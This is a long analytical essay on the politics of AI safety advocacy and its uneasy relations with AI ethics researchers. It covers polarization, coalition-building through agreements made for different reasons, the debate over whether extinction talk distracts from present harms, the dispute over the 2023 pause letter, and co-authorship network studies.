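A LessWrong reviewer later gave the essay a score of zero but accepted that its factual statements were true. The reviewer argued that American voters are split into two hostile camps, and that any issue they care about will divide them along party lines unless the country adopts something like proportional representation. On this view, advocates need public attention to get strong laws passed, but that attention turns AI safety into a partisan cause, and cooperative conduct makes little difference to either effect.

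If this is right, much of Ngo's case for restraint fails, because the hostility would have come anyway. But the reviewer did not test the claim against other issues. Even if AI was bound to divide the parties, advocates' behaviour could affect how bitterly they divided and which party became the opponent. Advocates also cannot avoid the trade-off by staying quiet, since AI will attract attention as it becomes more powerful, whether or not they campaign.

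Advocates may have some choice about timing. A commenter called Noosphere89 regretted that AI governance advocates had tried "to ride the wave too early", and endorsed a suggestion that the 2023 letter calling for a pause should have come out in spring 2026 instead, when ordinary people might be frightened enough to support it. Waiting would have delayed the letter's warning by three years.

Ngo puts more of the blame on safety advocates' conduct. In the summer of 2026, an alignment organisation called Resolution withdrew its job offer to him because of his public political opinions. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he argued that if safety advocates had been more committed to seeking the truth a decade earlier, people working on AI governance would probably not have sided with the Democrats so closely that they put off Trump's movement. He now considered himself right-wing, and thought a right-winger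 would bring Resolution political capital.

In the same discussion, a commenter asked Ngo how declining to call posts by a pro-deportation account reprehensible fitted with his writing about polarization. He answered that he did not think the account was doing robustly good work, and that declining to condemn something is closer to inaction than to action. He also admitted that he should have spoken up more about Trump's bad behaviour, including corruption. An advocate who tries to win the trust of one political camp can easily lose the trust of the other, and the 2024 essay contains no advice for this.

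### From seeking power to using it well

By 2025 Ngo had turned from how safety advocates gain power to what they might do with it. *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (Ngo, 2025), a talk he gave to effective altruists in Boston before the 2024 election, describes three waves of AI safety. From about 2005 to 2013 people worked out the basic ideas, then they raised money and built organisations, and by the time of ChatGPT they were affecting national politics. Ngo argued that a start-up that fails mostly hurts itself, but a movement that shapes regulation can do enormous harm, so it is no longer enough to aim for a *large* effect.

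He cited environmentalism as a warning, blaming it for obstructing nuclear power and other clean energy. He imagined AI safety going wrong in a similar way, by burdening companies with rules that hinder safety techniques or by centralising control of AI so much that a takeover becomes easier. He recommended virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do, because politics has few clear rules and people will only work with someone whose motives they trust. He compared safety advocates to first responders, who are essential in an emergency but will make a mess if they try to do the whole job themselves.

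Ngo also expected the safety movement to divide over central control. Some people want it because they fear that AI will let terrorists or small companies do terrible damage, while others fear the control itself. He associated the first group with Democrats and the second with Republicans, and suggested that regulation needs checks and balances that both could trust, like those in the US Constitution.

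Raemon, replying on LessWrong, said that urging people to be virtuous doesn't tell them what to do, because it matters a lot which virtues they have. Noosphere89 doubted that safety advocates are on the same team as the rest of humanity, and wanted them to be ready to win power struggles if survival required it, for instance by restricting open-source AI.

Other listeners objected to the politics. In the replies to *Third wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter pointed out that the left also worries about concentrated power, as its support for antitrust law and its dislike of the data company Palantir show. People who distrust technology companies could join coalitions with safety advocates. A critic of mainstream environmentalism found Ngo's account so extreme that it was hard to take seriously. Ngo conceded that it was "probably a bit of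 an own goal" in a talk about AI, but thought it worth losing some listeners to change the minds of others more deeply. That may work for an essayist, but it is riskier for a movement that needs legitimacy with people who disagree with it.

### The 2026 retrospective

Ngo went further in *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026), arguing that the community had used its power badly. According to Ngo, the community planned to advance alignment, the work of making AI pursue intended goals, faster than AI's capabilities, but it instead helped to advance capabilities, and parts of it became powerful by doing so. Open Philanthropy, for example, gave OpenAI $30 million in exchange for a board seat. That was 3% of the $1 billion that donors had pledged, but if they gave $133 million, as TechCrunch reported, it was over a fifth of the total.

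Ngo calls this tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals *pessimization*. In *Pragmatism and Pessimization* he concludes that alignment researchers as a community no longer have any "moral right" to seek power for altruistic reasons. He objects to people who care about alignment gaining power under false pretences or without the integrity to match, not to their having it. He wants them to act as if they were choosing for many people in the field, to say publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, to admit when those beliefs prove wrong, and sometimes to give up money or prestige.

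His account of the history is open to dispute. One commenter suggested that capabilities were simply easier to advance than alignment, and that drawing attention to powerful AI was bound to make some people race to build it. If so, better conduct might not have changed much. Wei Dai, an early contributor to LessWrong, noted that Yudkowsky's institute had itself planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team, which makes it harder to blame the people who came later with more money.

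The proposed norms also have a practical problem. A researcher replied that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take. In early 2023, his group had thought of ways to make language models more capable, kept quiet about them, and then struggled to find funding and keep staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for integrity, became widely known by leaving OpenAI in protest, which he could do only because he had joined it. Someone who had refused to join would have shown at least as much integrity but received little attention for it.

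Other critics thought Ngo was telling the movement to give up power just when it needed more. *Pragmatisation is the Way Forward* (2026) calls his faith in norms politically naive and argues that even a flawed regulator affects the world more than a blog post with better norms. Ngo lists trying to alert the US government among the community's current mistakes, but *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* (2026) defends it as one of the few ways to deal with laboratories such as Elon Musk's xAI. It concludes that preventing a catastrophe probably requires far more political power than the community has.

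That could be true without refuting Ngo, because the power need not belong to the safety community. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) suggests that the field may need a broader base to achieve its goals. A law that unions, ethics researchers and safety groups all support is harder to portray as one faction's bid for control, but the safety groups would have to let the others help write it.

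## Agreeing on policy without agreeing on reasons

Safety groups, ethics researchers and unions will not soon agree on whether AI could wipe out humanity, so if they are to support the same law, they will have to do so for different reasons. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people agree on a measure but not on the reasons for it.

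### From the courts to AI policy

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) observed that judges and lawyers in a legal dispute try to agree on the result and a fairly narrow explanation of it, going no deeper than the case requires. One judge may value free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another because adults should decide for themselves what to say. Both can rule that the police were wrong to arrest a man for handing out leaflets. Sunstein considered such agreements an important source of social stability and a way for people to show each other respect. In his Tanner Lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, he suggested that they also play a large part in democratic discussion outside the courts.

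People can also agree on an abstraction and disagree about what it requires. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, gives freedom of speech and equality under the law as examples. He thinks such agreements help people write a constitution, while agreements on particular practices help them live under one. AI policy already has plenty of these abstractions, such as "responsible AI", which almost everybody endorses.

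In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI. Stix was then coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI, and Maas worked at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. They set two conditions for using it. The underlying disagreement should look intractable, either because nobody expects to resolve it soon or because people lack the time to work through it. There should also be an urgent practical problem both sides want to address.

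The disagreement about extinction still looks intractable. Nearly five years after Stix and Maas wrote, El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) disputed each step of the argument that self-improving AI would lead to human extinction. Urgency is harder to establish, and Stix and Maas admit that they are assuming it and that others might reasonably say AI problems can wait.

They suggest four areas where agreement should be possible: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, limits on military AI, protection of public debate from disinformation, and protection of people from manipulation and opaque management. On the last, one person may worry about surveillance today and another about a future generation using AI to fix its values permanently, but both could support a law restricting the tools. On military AI, activists and lawyers had already worked alongside the Future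 of Life Institute for years.

Stix and Maas also argue from history that divided experts lose influence. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly in 2003, which reduced their field to a caricature. By contrast, biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 set shared standards for genetic engineering, and a united group of scientists helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Three selected cases are weak evidence, and the missile scientists already agreed closely on what they wanted.

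### An audit that two groups want

Campos and Schiff list independent auditing among the concerns that AI safety and AI ethics may share. A safety group might want auditors to find out whether a model could escape its developer's control or help somebody make a biological weapon. An ethics group might want them to find out whether a system rejects Black applicants more often than equally qualified white ones. Both groups can campaign for the same bill as long as it requires only that high-risk AI systems pass an independent audit.

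The safety group and the ethics group will start to disagree once someone has to define which systems the bill covers. The safety group would probably define them by the computing power used in training, since it worries most about the largest models. That rule would miss a small hiring program trained with little computing power, which is just what the ethics group wants to inspect. If the bill instead covers any system that makes decisions about jobs, loans or policing, it may miss a powerful general model that nobody has yet used that way.

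The audits also differ. Auditors looking for dangerous capabilities want to examine a model before release, because a company cannot take back weights it has published. Discrimination often appears only in use, because it depends on who applies and what the employer does with the scores. Auditors looking for it therefore need records of real decisions, broken down by race and sex. The ethics group will want the results published so that rejected applicants can use them in court. The safety group may want to keep some results secret, because a detailed account of how a model helped someone make a weapon would help others make one.

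The two groups may also disagree about how the agency should divide its auditors' time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agency has 100 auditor-weeks a year, that an audit for dangerous capabilities takes 10 weeks and that one for discrimination takes 2. After auditing five large models, the agency has 50 weeks left, enough for 25 hiring systems. If the safety group then persuades it to double the length of the capability audits, the five models take up all 100 weeks. With no time left to audit hiring systems, the law that the ethics group helped to pass would do nothing for the people the group wanted to protect.

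Stix and Maas foresaw this kind of trouble, warning that such agreements can be brittle because partners who skip their underlying disagreement may not know where their agreement ends until a new question comes up. They also call the agreement a stopgap, since partners who settle quickly on one policy may never have the longer conversation that would have led both to prefer another. They consider a sloppy agreement on vague principles the worst outcome, because the partners stop discussing their differences and still have no usable policy. They would rather see a certification scheme with named safety tests than a statement that developers should be responsible. A broad coalition's declaration in 2026 was a real agreement among people with different reasons, and one can ask whether it is specific enough to be usable as policy.

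The two groups could avoid much of the trouble by writing the bill in two parts, each with its own coverage, tests and budget, and by setting a date to review it. The parts would still share much, including rules on auditors' independence and access. Bristow and colleagues mention an open letter that called for a safe harbor for independent evaluation, which protects people who test AI systems in good faith from being sued or losing their accounts. Someone testing for bias needs this protection as much as someone testing for knowledge of weapons, so the groups' agreement on it is likely to survive the drafting.

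### The distraction argument, step by step

An ethics researcher might refuse to support even a well-drafted joint bill because she thinks an alliance with safety advocates draws attention to extinction and away from the people she is trying to help. A *Nature* editorial made a general version of this argument in June 2023, calling narratives about existential risk unconstructive. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply published in 2024, cites similar dismissals in the *Washington Post*.

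*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument in two steps. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer those discussions toward the future, and leads politicians to write bills about future AI. The second is that if it does these things, it distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either step. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so their reasoning is worth checking.

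They see no evidence that warnings caused the investment boom. Funding for generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure, and they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the warnings. That is plausible for 2023 but less convincing for earlier years, when people worried about superintelligence helped launch leading laboratories.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that the executives owe their prominence to money and power they already had, and that many academics also signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. But executives can benefit from talking about extinction risk even if it did not make them prominent. Bristow and colleagues describe how such talk makes a company's products sound powerful, attracts recruits, and lets the company call for regulation of future machines while avoiding questions about copyright and surveillance.

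Swoboda and colleagues argue that companies do not dwell on the future, citing Google's chief executive, who in 2024 called biased and inaccurate output from its image generator unacceptable. But a company in a scandal has to talk about it, so this example reveals little about what companies discuss at other times. *Brainrot* (2026) offers a better reason to doubt that companies will forget about bias. It argues that they prioritize discrimination and hate speech partly because courts can fine them or force them out of the market, though it leaves the size of that effect to future research. A company that fears a lawsuit will probably keep working on bias whatever people say about extinction.

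The second step depends on whether the two sides are drawing on a fixed supply. Suppose a newspaper runs ten stories about AI a month, eight of them on present harms. Extinction then becomes news, and the paper starts running twenty a month, ten on extinction and ten on present harms. Present harms now get two more stories a month, but their share of the coverage has fallen from 80% to 50%. An ethics researcher may correctly notice that the share fell, and a safety advocate that the number of stories on present harms rose.

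### Public attention

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people and registered their hypotheses beforehand. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each treatment group read five headlines, with opening lines, about existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI, and a control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would sound alike.

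In the first experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. In the second they rated how likely the harm was and how much it would matter, and in the third they rated all three. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of *immediate* harms. Its last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of comparisons.

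| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
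| Their impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the fall of 0.42 points fits the distraction argument. Its p-value was just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. People also continued to rate immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

These results show what readers think after seeing one set of headlines. Participants could rate every danger highly without having to choose between them, as an editor must when deciding which story to run. Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether stories about extinction displace stories about bias, or how years of such coverage affect people. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

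Some safety advocates have drawn the broader conclusion that one worry about AI usually strengthens another. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, makes this argument. It also takes the study to show that the distraction claim is false, and cites Hoes's description of the extinction scenarios as "sci-fi doom" as evidence that she was not biased in their favour. The first experiment gives the broader claim some support, since headlines about extinction slightly raised concern about immediate harms, but the effect was weaker in the third. Swoboda and colleagues add that Google searches related to AI ethics held steady or grew as existential risk became news.

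Safety campaigners may need the ethics agenda to hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who come from campaign and policy groups, argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, but that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Money, lawmakers' time and credit

Hoes and Gilardi did not study funders or legislators. AlgorithmWatch says ideas about superintelligence influence how funders allocate resources, and cites $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to safety research. But Open Philanthropy would probably not have spent that money on work on bias instead.

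Funding for AI ethics grew over the same period. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the pause letter, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. That November, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, well before the $500 million pledge of 2025. In *AI Ethics Grants*, a post on a grant-services blog, Almeida (2026) says that funding for AI ethics, fairness and governance research has never been larger, though the total includes $40 million from Open Philanthropy.

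Much of the new safety money also comes from sources that were never likely to fund ethics research. The forecasts for 2026 in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to about $1.8 billion, with some double counting. They include $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is a large stake in OpenAI. Coefficient Giving says that AI safety philanthropy depends heavily on its funding and that other donors could correct its blind spots. The two fields probably compete for money mainly where a university or government agency splits one budget between them, but there is little evidence on how often that happens.

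Legislators' time is closer to fixed, since a committee that spends an afternoon on bioweapons cannot spend it on hiring software. Swoboda and colleagues note that Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's 2023 executive order dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the distraction argument better, because three of its four risk roundtables covered subjects related to existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues think this is natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits concentrate on warming rather than air pollution. But companies also sell biased software across borders, so the comparison only partly justifies the agenda.

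Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed reports from all 18 US state AI committees that had published one. The committees wrote more about AI's benefits than its risks, which they tended to treat superficially, so enthusiasm for the technology may also be distracting lawmakers from present harms. However, committee reports are only early advice, and legislators may divide their attention differently when they vote. At the federal level, the Trump administration began dismantling Biden's AI policies, which it saw as barriers to innovation.

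Credit may be the hardest of the four to divide. A news story usually quotes one or two experts, so presenting one person as having seen the danger coming leaves someone else out. Bristow and colleagues report that some ethics researchers damaged their careers by raising concerns, often at companies that now invest in safety researchers' concerns, or at least claim to take them seriously. Someone in that position could feel robbed even if her research budget had doubled. That may help explain why the distraction argument remains so bitter even though the evidence on attention and money is fairly reassuring. Safety advocates could easily reduce the problem in their citations, because citing a second paper takes nothing away from the first, but they cannot create more space in news coverage.

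### How far the demands coincide

An incompletely theorized agreement lets each group keep its own reasons, but Gideon Futerman wanted a deeper agreement. In *We are fighting a shared battle* he argued that existential and everyday harms both come from a few companies taking risks on everyone's behalf without oversight. It hardly matters to his argument whether AI is a "stochastic parrot" that merely imitates language or is close to superintelligence, because the same companies are responsible either way. He thought both groups should want to slow or halt the research, reduce the hype and bring in public scrutiny. He suggested doing this through competition law, liability for harmful output, copyright suits and controls on computing power.

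Futerman came from the debate over solar geoengineering. He wrote that smaller and poorer coalitions in that debate had held back the technology for at least a decade. He also thought the groups could learn from each other. Ethics researchers had been better at deflating hype, while safety researchers had developed training methods that made chatbots behave more ethically.

The commenter David Mathers objected that the size of the danger matters a great deal. If superintelligence is not a real prospect, the benefits of AI may well outweigh its harms, just as wind farms can be worth building even though they hurt some wildlife. Futerman answered that he was addressing people who already thought the risks too high. This makes his argument more consistent but shrinks his coalition, since an ethics researcher who wants fairer hiring software may be happy for AI research to continue. Another commenter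 doubted that the United States and China would give up a technology with military uses while tensions between them were rising.

It is easier to defend the claim that the two sides want largely the same policies, whatever they think about the cause. Campos and Schiff mention privacy, manipulation, misinformation, job losses and human rights as possible shared concerns. Bristow and colleagues point to joint letters on bringing general-purpose AI under the European Union's AI Act and on restricting non-consensual deepfakes. People can also support safeguards against reckless developers and malicious users without believing in superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that such safeguards alone would deal with existential risk, because knowing which kinds of recklessness matter most may require studying how an AI takeover could happen.

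Not all demands overlap, and some conflict. Removing biased text from training data may reduce discrimination but do nothing to keep a powerful model under control. Some safety advocates have preferred to have few AI companies, because fewer competitors might race less, while people who worry about corporate power want more of them. Someone who thinks extinction is likely might accept surveillance that a civil liberties lawyer would not. The two groups probably agree most on rules that make companies disclose and answer for what they do, and least on rules about who may build AI.

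### Two camps or many?

Bristow and colleagues think it is a mistake to start by dividing the debate into two sides. People also disagree about whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether open models are dangerous, and how much control anyone has over the direction of technology, and their answers don't fit neatly with either side. Accelerationists, security professionals, libertarians and people in poorer countries have their own views, and the left and the right are each divided over whether to take uncontrollable AI seriously.

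Describing people as two camps can also help to divide them. Once people see themselves as teams, they find it easier to stereotype each other and harder to hear views that belong to neither side. Bristow and colleagues therefore value "surprising validators", people who publicly agree with the other side or criticise their own. An ethics researcher who says some recent AI progress is real will probably persuade her colleagues better than a safety advocate could. Bristow and colleagues also recommend assigning different concerns to different teams within one institution, and testing disputed claims wherever possible, as Hoes and Gilardi later did.

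Still, the division is real. The two sides rarely write papers together, although papers do engage across the divide in several ways, including critical bridging, in which the two sides work together and state their disagreements openly. People's opinions vary more than their professional networks do. A safety group looking for partners can expect to find sympathetic ethics researchers, but those researchers may not speak for their field.

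### When the values conflict

Some critics reject building bridges altogether. Bristow and colleagues believe these critics are a minority, but they withheld the references to protect the people involved, so readers cannot check the claim.

Part of the objection is moral. Some ethics researchers trace concern about existential risk to eugenics, through a group of futurist and utilitarian movements they call TESCREAL, and conclude that research on it has no moral or intellectual legitimacy. Someone who believes this would see signing a joint letter as lending respectability to a harmful ideology. Safety researchers reply that the label groups together quite different ideas. Bristow and colleagues suggest separating the general concept of AI safety from particular versions of it, since a person can want AI to be safe without wanting technology to remake humanity. This is a good answer to people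 who object to the ideas, but it will not satisfy those who object to the movement's leaders or donors.

The groups also disagree about whose interests come first. A safety advocate who gives great weight to future generations may think even a small reduction in extinction risk outweighs a serious injustice to a minority today. Her partners in an ethics group then have reason to fear that she will trade away the discrimination clauses to save the rest of the bill. They can reduce this danger, though not remove it, by insisting that both groups publicly commit to supporting neither part of the bill without the other. A group that regards the other's success as a harm in itself should not make the deal.

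Others may ask for little in return for cooperating. According to Bristow and colleagues, some ethics researchers want safety researchers to acknowledge that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. A safety advocate can acknowledge this without changing her beliefs about the danger.

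## Relations with AI ethics researchers

Safety advocates and AI ethics researchers quarrelled in public twice in the spring of 2023. They disagreed about whether AI could threaten humanity, but much of the anger was about credit. Ethics researchers felt that they had warned about the technology years earlier, that some of them had lost their jobs for it, and that few people had listened until more famous people said something similar.

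### The pause letter's first footnote

In December 2020 Google forced out Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, after a long dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Within two weeks more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition denouncing her dismissal, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). Google later forced out Margaret Mitchell, who had also worked on the paper. The published version, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), encouraged researchers to look beyond ever larger language models. By June 2022 Gebru and Mitchell were warning that companies were racing to deploy bigger models without enough guardrails, according to AlterNet's *These former Google researchers warned about the limits of artificial intelligence* (2022).

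The following March, the Future of Life Institute's pause letter opened by claiming that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society, and cited *Stochastic Parrots* in the first footnote as evidence. Gebru objected that one of the paper's main points was that claiming language models have such intelligence is itself among the biggest harms they cause. "They basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper?" she asked, as quoted in Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*.

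Gebru, Mitchell and two co-authors replied in a joint statement. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, and said they had proposed these themselves in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they said regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. One of the four, the linguist Emily Bender, called some of the letter's claims "unhinged".

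In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defended the footnote. He said that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. That rule is reasonable, but the institute had broken it, because Gebru rejected the sentence with the footnote. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whom the institute also cited, objected too. She had argued that existing AI could worsen dangers such as nuclear war and climate change, and pointed out that AI need not reach human-level intelligence to do so. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whose work the institute also cited, stood by the letter.

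In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff called discrimination, lost jobs and other present harms "deeply concerning". They listed measures they had supported against these harms, including the EU's AI Act, and thanked "many scholars" without naming any. While writing the letter, they had consulted experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. Gebru's surprise suggests that nobody showed her a draft. If somebody had, the institute could have quickly learned about the problem and cited her paper for the watermarking proposal instead.

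### Hinton's remark and Whittaker's answer

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, left Google and began warning that AI might take control from people. He told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Korn reports in *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’* that Hinton had declined to sign the pause letter because he thought China would carry on if America stopped.

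Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, had organised Google employees against a military drone contract. She left Google in 2019 and says she was pushed out, though Google says she chose to go. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she called Hinton's interviews a "redemption tour". She said she had seen no solidarity from him when Gebru and Mitchell took real risks much earlier in their careers. The harms they had described fell on Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers, and she took his remark to mean "Those aren't existential to me."

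Mitchell made a similar complaint in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023). She was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a powerful position at Google, especially after Gebru's dismissal.

Hinton and Whittaker were partly talking about different things, he about a danger to humanity as a whole and she about harm that can ruin the lives of particular people. If AI could take over, he was right that this would be worse than biased software. But he didn't need to rank Gebru's work below his own to say so, and it was graceless to do so when she had lost her job at the company where he had kept his.

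Parts of Whittaker's reply were weak too. She suggested that Hinton feared superintelligent AI because men like him would no longer be the most powerful beings in the world, but she had no evidence of his motives. She also answered his warning by saying there was no evidence that AI models had a "spark of consciousness". But Hinton was worried that AI would manipulate people and evade restrictions, which it might do without being conscious.

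Whittaker's point about retaliation was much stronger. She argued that if senior researchers stay silent when a company punishes colleagues for raising concerns, they tacitly endorse the punishment, and others will be afraid to speak. This should matter even to safety advocates who don't care about AI ethics, because they rely on employees of AI companies to reveal dangerous behaviour by new models, and an employee who saw what happened to Gebru may decide to keep quiet. Despite her anger, Whittaker endorsed a joint declaration with safety advocates in 2026.

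### Who warned first, and who was heard

Who warned first depends on the danger. Yudkowsky's institute was worrying about losing control of AI in 2005, long before *Stochastic Parrots*. But Gebru, Mitchell and Bender have a good claim to early warnings about large language models, since they wrote that paper before ChatGPT, when most people had not heard of such systems. Hinton came late to both subjects. He told CNN he was "just a scientist who suddenly realized" that AI was becoming smarter than people.

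Whittaker complained more about whose warnings people take seriously than about dates. She said the people who raised the earliest and most specific concerns had generally been women, particularly Black women and other women of color. In her account, the public took the same subject seriously once it heard from "the father", a play on Hinton's nickname, the Godfather of AI. Her claim is hard to test. Decades of celebrated research would have brought Hinton attention whatever his race or sex, but women and Black researchers had less chance to build that kind of fame.

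In August 2023, Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* profiled Gebru and other women who had spoken out earlier. Some people who worried about advanced AI were also concerned about present harms. O'Brien notes that Bengio, who signed the pause letter, had for years expressed concern about job losses, automated weapons and biased data.

Hinton was not a safety advocate in 2020, so safety advocates could not have made him defend Gebru. But in 2023 they could have told audiences that other people had lost their jobs over warnings about the same technology. The institute was more directly responsible for its footnote, and the complaint about credit seems fair in that case.

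### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers with whom, looking for a broader pattern among researchers than a few public quarrels can show. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for terms associated with safety or ethics, then used a language model to discard irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers. They then mapped the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers.

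They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within a group. Yet the figure was only 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. It may seem impossible for the overall figure to be higher than both, but it follows from how they counted. If *S* is the number of collaborations within safety, *E* the number within ethics and *X* the number between them, the three shares are

- overall: (*S* + *E*) / (*S* + *E* + *X*)
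- safety: *S* / (*S* + *X*)
- ethics: *E* / (*E* + *X*).

A collaboration between safety and ethics researchers counts once in the overall share of within-group collaborations, but it lowers each group's own share. The published percentages imply about 277 collaborations within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the two, so the overall share is 491 out of 591, or 83.1%. The groups look considerably less insular when measured separately, since more than a quarter of the safety researchers' collaborations and nearly a third of the ethics researchers' were with the other group.

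This arithmetic works only if every author counts as either safety or ethics. But Roytburg and Miller class 51% of authors as mixed, because these authors' work contains terms from both lists. They must have either excluded the mixed authors from the 83.1% figure or assigned each of them to one side. If they excluded them, the figure covers only the other 49% of authors.

Authors who count as mixed don't necessarily work to connect the two fields. The safety list includes "AI transparency" and the ethics list includes "transparency", so an author may count as mixed for using a common word. Prolific authors also have more chances to use a term from the other list. The 51% is best read as a sign that many active researchers don't fit neatly into two camps.

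Some of the apparent preference for one's own side is also built into the labelling method. Roytburg and Miller label authors by the terms in their papers, so a joint paper counts toward the label of everyone who wrote it. If two researchers have each written two papers, one of them together, half of each researcher's label comes from the same document, which makes them more likely to receive the same label. Labelling each pair of co-authors by their other papers would avoid this and would probably give a figure below 83.1%.

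### Do a few people hold the fields together?

Roytburg and Miller also looked at the shortest chains of co-authors linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. The best-connected 1% of authors appeared in 58.0% of these chains, which suggests that contact between the fields depends on very few people.

To see how much of this was due to chance, they compared the real network with two kinds of randomized network, or null models. The first kept every co-author link but shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. The second kept each author's number of co-authors but changed who they were.

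| Share of shortest cross-group chains | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Through the top 5%, after removing 100 authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |

The top 1% would have been on 52.9% of the chains even if the labels had meant nothing. Most of the concentration therefore comes from how researchers collaborate in general, with a few prolific people connecting many others, rather than from a divide between safety and ethics.

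When Roytburg and Miller remove the 400 best-connected authors, the within-group share of collaborations rises from 83.1% to 90.7%. This suggests that prolific researchers account for a disproportionate share of the collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller call these links extremely fragile on weaker evidence, which is that the share running through the top 1% of authors falls to zero once they remove the 100 best-connected. The top 1% of 4,564 authors is only about 46 people, so removing 100 probably removes all of them, and the share also falls to zero in both random comparisons.

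They also counted how many pairs of researchers could be connected by a chain of at most five steps. Such chains connected 16.9% of cross-field pairs, compared with the 21.5% expected if the field labels were random. The separation looks real but modest. However, the chains connected only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, compared with 23.6% within safety, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of a given researcher in their own field. Part of the separation between the fields must therefore come from ethics researchers working in scattered teams. At seven steps, the difference between cross-field pairs and the average for within-field pairs was no longer statistically significant.

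There is probably a divide, but it is narrower than the headline suggests, and it is not good evidence of hostility. Researchers tend to write with people in their own department who use the same methods, and Roytburg and Miller did not compare safety and ethics with other neighbouring fields. They also mention that engineers often find calls for justice or inclusivity hard to turn into changes to a model, so even a sympathetic safety researcher may not know what a joint project would involve.

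### Four ways of treating the other field

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined what AI ethics and safety researchers write about each other, which co-authorship cannot show. Of the 3,555 papers they studied, 1,775 came from the two main AI ethics conferences, and 1,780 came from an earlier collection of safety research and from 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers.

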